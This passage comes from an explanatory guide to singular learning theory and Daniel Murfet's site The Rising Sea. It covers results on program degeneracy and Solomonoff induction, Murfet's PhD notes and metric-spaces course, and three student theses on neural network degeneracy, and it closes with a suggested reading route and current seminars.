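where wᵢ measures the noise in entry i. It follows that a program is nondegenerate exactly when every entry of its code affects the answers in its own independent way. If misreading entry 1 and misreading entry 2 spoil the same inputs in the same number of ways, the program is degenerate. Murfet and Troiani also proved a version for higher derivatives, which involve patterns of several errors.

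Error correction shows why the geometry matters. Suppose that a program depends on one entry of its code, which the machine misreads with probability w. If it reads the entry once, H = w² and λ = 1/2. If it reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, a wrong answer needs at least two misreadings, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. H is then about 9w⁴, so λ = 1/4. The two programs give the same answers when there is no noise, but the posterior increasingly favours the one that votes. With 1,000 examples, the difference in λ multiplies its odds by about 1,000^(1/4) ≈ 5.6. (This ignores constant factors and any extra code needed for the vote.)

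A preference for short programs would instead favor a program without voting, since voting takes more code. Murfet and Troiani use "structural Bayesianism" for the view that Bayesian learning selects for a program's internal structure as well as its predictions. One objection is that the singularity also depends on the universal machine that reads the code, the kind of noise and how long the program runs, so a low λ may reflect the machine as well as the program.

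Murfet and Troiani support the general claim that geometry reflects a program's structure with examples rather than a theorem because, as they point out, a program's "internal structure" has no general formal definition. They give three examples: error correction, programs that handle different inputs by separate routes, and a full calculation for a machine that looks for an A. They also rely on an example for their claim that typical programs are highly degenerate. The theorems are about Turing machines and Bayesian learning, and extending them to neural networks trained by gradient descent remains a hope.

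Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, return to the link between λ and program length. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction feeds random bits to a universal machine and asks how likely the output is to begin with some given data. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so data with short explanations are more probable. If M is the resulting probability of n observations, minus the logarithm of M is their code length. Troiani and Murfet proved that

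−log M ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where L is now the average loss on the observed data at the best setting, and m is the multiplicity. The right-hand side is Watanabe's formula for the free energy. The result holds for any statistical model that a computer can calculate and that meets some technical conditions.

The proof builds a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program picks a region of the parameter space at random, according to the prior, and generates an observation from the region's centre. As it generates more observations, it narrows to smaller and smaller parts of that region. The approximation errors shrink fast enough that the program's probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's, however many observations there are. This program is one of those that contribute to M, which gives the bound.

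The theorem bounds the code length from above, so a small λ guarantees a short code, but a large λ doesn't rule one out. If a program can compute the true distribution exactly, that program gives a bound with no log n term, so λ overstates the code length for such data once n is large.

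## How can a reader learn from the site, and where does it fall short?

Most of the study material on The Rising Sea consists of notes Murfet took during his PhD, a course on metric and Hilbert spaces that he taught to undergraduates in pure mathematics, and theses by his students. Neither the notes nor the course is an introduction to learning theory. The theses come closer, and one of them grew into a series of posts that a newcomer should probably read first.

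### The PhD notes

The 55 typed sets of notes depend heavily on one another. In *Lecture Notes* (2015), the page that lists them, Murfet gives most sets an acronym, which he uses in cross-references. A reader who sees "(MRS, Proposition 6)" has to find Proposition 6 in *Modules over a Ringed Space*. This suits someone checking a single fact but makes reading straight through harder, because a short proof may depend on results in several other files and, as Murfet warns, some references may lead to notes he never put online.

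Eight of the geometry sets have section numbers that match Hartshorne's textbook, two cover Hideyuki Matsumura's commutative algebra, and another covers a book by Bo Stenström on rings. Murfet openly calls one set "quite rough in places" and another "not yet complete", and says a third probably came from Grothendieck's treatise, "but I don't recall". The praise from nLab, a wiki that also calls the notes "useful", is a good sign because its contributors know this mathematics well, but it doesn't show that they checked all 55 documents.

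*Foundations for Category Theory* (2006) is a good sample, because Murfet describes it as the logical background for all the others. It deals with a problem of size. The category of groups should have every group as an object, but there is no set of all groups. Any set can serve as the single element of a one-element group, so a set of all groups would give a set of all sets. The sets that are not members of themselves would then form a set R, and R would be a member of itself exactly when it was not.

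One response is to allow classes, collections too large to be sets. The groups then form a class. But a class can't be a member of anything, and category theorists often want to collect the maps between two large categories into a new category. Each of those maps is a class, so the theory doesn't allow the collection.

Grothendieck's answer was the universe, which nLab's *Grothendieck universe* describes as a set U large enough that the standard operations on its members, such as taking unions or the set of all subsets, produce only members of U. Mathematicians call the members of U small. The collection of all small groups isn't small, but it is still a set, so they can use it in further constructions. There is a category of all small categories, for example, though nLab's *category theory and foundations* notes that it isn't small itself.

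Using universes requires an extra axiom, and Grothendieck assumed that every set belongs to some universe. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that a universe containing an infinite set exists. Such a universe would be a model of those axioms, so a proof that it exists would also prove the axioms consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that they can't prove their own consistency.

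Most readers can accept this and move on, but it matters in Murfet's notes on triangulated categories, where he forms quotients of categories. A map in the quotient can pass through any third object, so there may be too many maps between two objects to form a small set.

### The course and the Bellman equation

Metric and Hilbert Spaces is the most complete resource on the site for someone studying alone. Its course page, *MAST30026* (2018), has notes for 21 lectures, recordings from 2018, tutorial sheets, assignments from four years with solutions by students, and a 2018 exam with solutions. Murfet told his 2021 class that most exam questions would be identical or very similar to the lecture exercises, so most of the learning should come from doing those exercises, though not all of them have solutions.

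The course begins with rotations of the plane and ends with Fourier series, which express a periodic function as a sum of waves. The middle lectures develop the idea of functions as points in a space, with a distance between any two. Lecture 14 uses this idea in the only part of the course that deals directly with AI.

The lecture is about Banach's fixed point theorem. Suppose a function f shrinks distances, so that f(x) and f(y) are never more than γ times as far apart as x and y, for some fixed γ below 1. Suppose also that the space is complete, meaning that any sequence whose points bunch ever closer together has a limit in the space. Then exactly one point satisfies f(x) = x, and applying f repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence that converges to it. If the first step has length D, the next steps are at most γD, γ²D and so on, so the points bunch together and have a limit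 because the space is complete. There can't be two fixed points, because f would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were.

Murfet gives the application to reinforcement learning as an exercise. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with rewards counting for less the later they arrive. If the agent has a fixed way of choosing its actions, the values satisfy the Bellman equation

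V(s) = r(s) + γ × average of V(s′)

where r(s) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side turns any guess at V into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most D in every situation, then their averages also differ by at most D, and the new guesses differ by at most γD. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it by starting with any guess and repeating the update.

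For example, suppose situation A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, while B gives no reward and leads back to A. With γ = 0.9, the true values are about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. If both guesses start at zero, the largest error is 5.26. After one round the guesses are 1 and 0, and the largest error is 4.74. After two rounds the guesses are 1 and 0.9, and the largest error is 4.26. Each round multiplies the largest error by 0.9, so it falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 rounds, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097.

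The argument works only if γ is below 1. Slides from the University of Edinburgh give the same proof, but their example of an agent moving at random on a grid has γ = 1. The method still works there because the agent is sure to reach a final square eventually, but Banach's theorem alone doesn't prove that it does. A more serious limit is that the computer must update every situation separately. A game like Go has far too many positions for that, so programs train a neural network to estimate the values, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimates converge.

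### Three theses on neural networks

Liam Carroll's *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the phases of singular learning theory in networks with two layers and only a few units. In one experiment, a network with two hidden units learns from data generated by another network of the same kind. Carroll rotated the generating network's two units towards each other until a single unit could replace both. The learning network then had two kinds of exact solution, one in which one unit is switched off and one in which both contribute.

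The posterior strongly favoured switching one unit off. It had already moved to this solution before the rotation was complete, when two units still fit slightly better. This is the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity that Watanabe's formula predicts, and Carroll calls it a first-order transition because the posterior jumps from one phase to another.

Carroll's other experiment uses three units whose weights cancel. Each unit computes max(0, z) from its total input z, and

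max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

so reversing the sign of z in all three units changes the output by the sum of the three zs. If the weights add up to zero, that sum is a constant, which the network can absorb elsewhere. The reversed network is then a second exact solution. When Carroll rescaled one of the generating network's weights, the weights no longer cancelled, and the reversed solution dropped out of the posterior. Carroll calls this a second-order transition.

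Carroll located the phases visually, by plotting where the samples fell, rather than by estimating λ, which isn't strictly defined for these networks because max(0, z) has a corner. Watanabe has a separate bound for such cases, based on the size of the smallest network that computes the same function, which is five parameters with one unit and nine with two. The prior also favoured small weights, which may have helped the solution with a unit switched off. The same pattern appeared with a flatter prior, but the sampling became unstable.

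Spencer Wong's *From Analytic to Algebraic* (2022) concerns a step that comes before any blow-up. Many networks use smooth units such as tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The loss is then an infinite power series in the weights, and polynomials are much easier to handle. Suppose that a network with two such units computes a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), and the right answer is always 0. For small weights, the output is a series in x whose coefficients are, apart from fixed numbers,

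- p₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂
- p₃ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³
- p₅ = a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵

and so on without end. The loss is zero when all of them are zero. But p₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)p₃ − b₁²b₂²p₁, and each later coefficient follows from the two before it in the same way. If p₁ and p₃ are zero, so are the rest. Near zero weights, the loss therefore has the same learning coefficient as the polynomial p₁² + p₃², and blow-ups can begin from there.

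Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2022) studies which settings of the weights give exactly the same function. In a tanh network, swapping two units, or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, never changes the function. With 10 units, this gives about 3.7 billion copies of almost every setting. But the copies are separate points, so they don't make the loss flat in any direction or lower λ.

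The exceptions are settings with redundant units. Suppose two units have incoming weights 2 and −2 and outgoing weights 1 and 3. Since tanh(−2x) = −tanh(2x), their total output is −2 tanh(2x), which one unit could produce alone. The other can then have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weight. The output could also shift gradually from the first unit to the other, so a continuous path leads from one arrangement to its mirror image.

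In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) returned to these settings and called them a "vanishing minority", which raises the objection that weights picked at random will never be exactly redundant. Carroll's first experiment suggests a reply, because the posterior moved to a redundant solution before that solution was exactly right. In *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2024) gives efficient methods for shrinking a redundant network as far as possible without changing its function, and argues that the results also bear on networks that are only close to redundant. Experiments are needed to measure how close large trained networks come to being redundant.

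### From Carroll's thesis to *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*

Carroll later turned the thesis into five posts, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Carroll writes in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that a grant from the Long Term Future Fund paid for the work, and that the posts were timed to coincide with the first workshop on the theory and alignment, in June 2023. Murfet supervised the thesis and edited the posts.

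The posts explain λ as an effective number of dimensions, then cover the free energy formula, how small networks are singular, and the experiments on phases. Carroll assumes some Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, but no algebraic geometry. In another post, written with Edmund Lau, Carroll explains the work by Chen and colleagues on pentagons and hexagons.

In the posts, Carroll contrasts Watanabe's theory with a classical theory that measures complexity by counting parameters, but not all older theories count parameters. VC theory, a standard account of generalisation from the 1970s, depends on how many different ways a model can label a set of examples. VC theory also fails to explain why large networks generalise, but for other reasons.

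### A route to singular learning theory

To learn the theory, readers who already know the statistics should start with Carroll's posts and go back for the mathematics when they need it. Those who prefer to start from the foundations can take Murfet's course first. Lectures 6 to 9 cover continuity and compactness, including the theorem that a continuous function on a compact space has a lowest value, so that a best setting of the parameters exists. Lecture 13 covers spaces of functions and convergence of functions. Lectures 18 to 20 cover Lᵖ and Hilbert spaces, which Watanabe uses when he treats the loss on a random example as a point in a space of functions. The lecture on special relativity is enjoyable but not needed for the theory.

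The next step is to learn about singularities, starting with Murfet's notes for the 2021 talk *Introduction to singularity theory* and then the PhD notes on blowing up. The PhD notes are more general than the theory requires. It is enough to be able to do a few blow-ups by hand and see how the integral for λ changes. Carroll's posts then connect the geometry to statistics and neural networks.

The last things to read are Watanabe's two textbooks, which LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* lists as the references for the subject. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), known as the green book, is easier to start with. It has exercises in every chapter and covers models that can't match the truth exactly, but it takes some technical results from the earlier grey book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), which has the full proofs.

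On this route a reader can skip nearly all of the PhD notes. Schemes let geometers study equations over any number system, including whole numbers and remainders, but a network's parameters are real numbers. Derived categories organise the calculation of cohomology, a family of invariants that isn't used to define or estimate λ. Watanabe does rely on one deep theorem of algebraic geometry, Hironaka's, but a reader can use it without studying the proof. The notes on schemes would help someone who wanted to follow that proof or work on Murfet's older subjects.

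### What is missing, and where to continue

The site has no textbook on singular learning theory and no page that puts the relevant items in order. It also has no course on probability or statistics, and a lack of background in these is a bigger obstacle for most newcomers than a lack of geometry. Some of the material is hard to use. For instance, the notes on the opening sections of Hartshorne are handwritten, with corrections. The news stops in 2022, so the site doesn't cover the methods for estimating λ in large networks or the experiments that use them.

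Seminars fill part of the gap. Murfet and Troiani ran the CGL Seminar every second Thursday in Melbourne and online, apparently in 2021, judging by its dates. The scheduled talks are about logic, matrix factorisations and Turing machines, although the seminar's subtitle mentions statistical learning theory. Most talks have notes or videos, and they are more useful as background to Murfet's work on programs and proofs. The metauni seminar of 2022 and 2023, which has recordings, is a better choice for learning theory.

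Readers can continue with more current material at *singular learning theory 2026* (2026), a course website with lecture notes that grow as the course proceeds. The course's sessions in May 2026 covered the passage from analytic functions to polynomials, as in Wong's thesis, and the values of λ for particular models. The reading list includes Watanabe's books, the metauni recordings and Shaowei Lin's 2011 PhD thesis, recommended as "well-structured and good to read". Anyone can also join the *Singular Learning Theory Seminar*, a weekly online group that includes introductory lectures.

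Mathematicians who are more interested in AI safety than in this one theory can look at the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025), a programme that Murfet organised that November with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. The organisers wanted to help mathematicians who want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". The sessions included an introduction by Murfet, a talk on Solomonoff induction by Cole Wyeth, and a Q&A with Lau, who by then worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.
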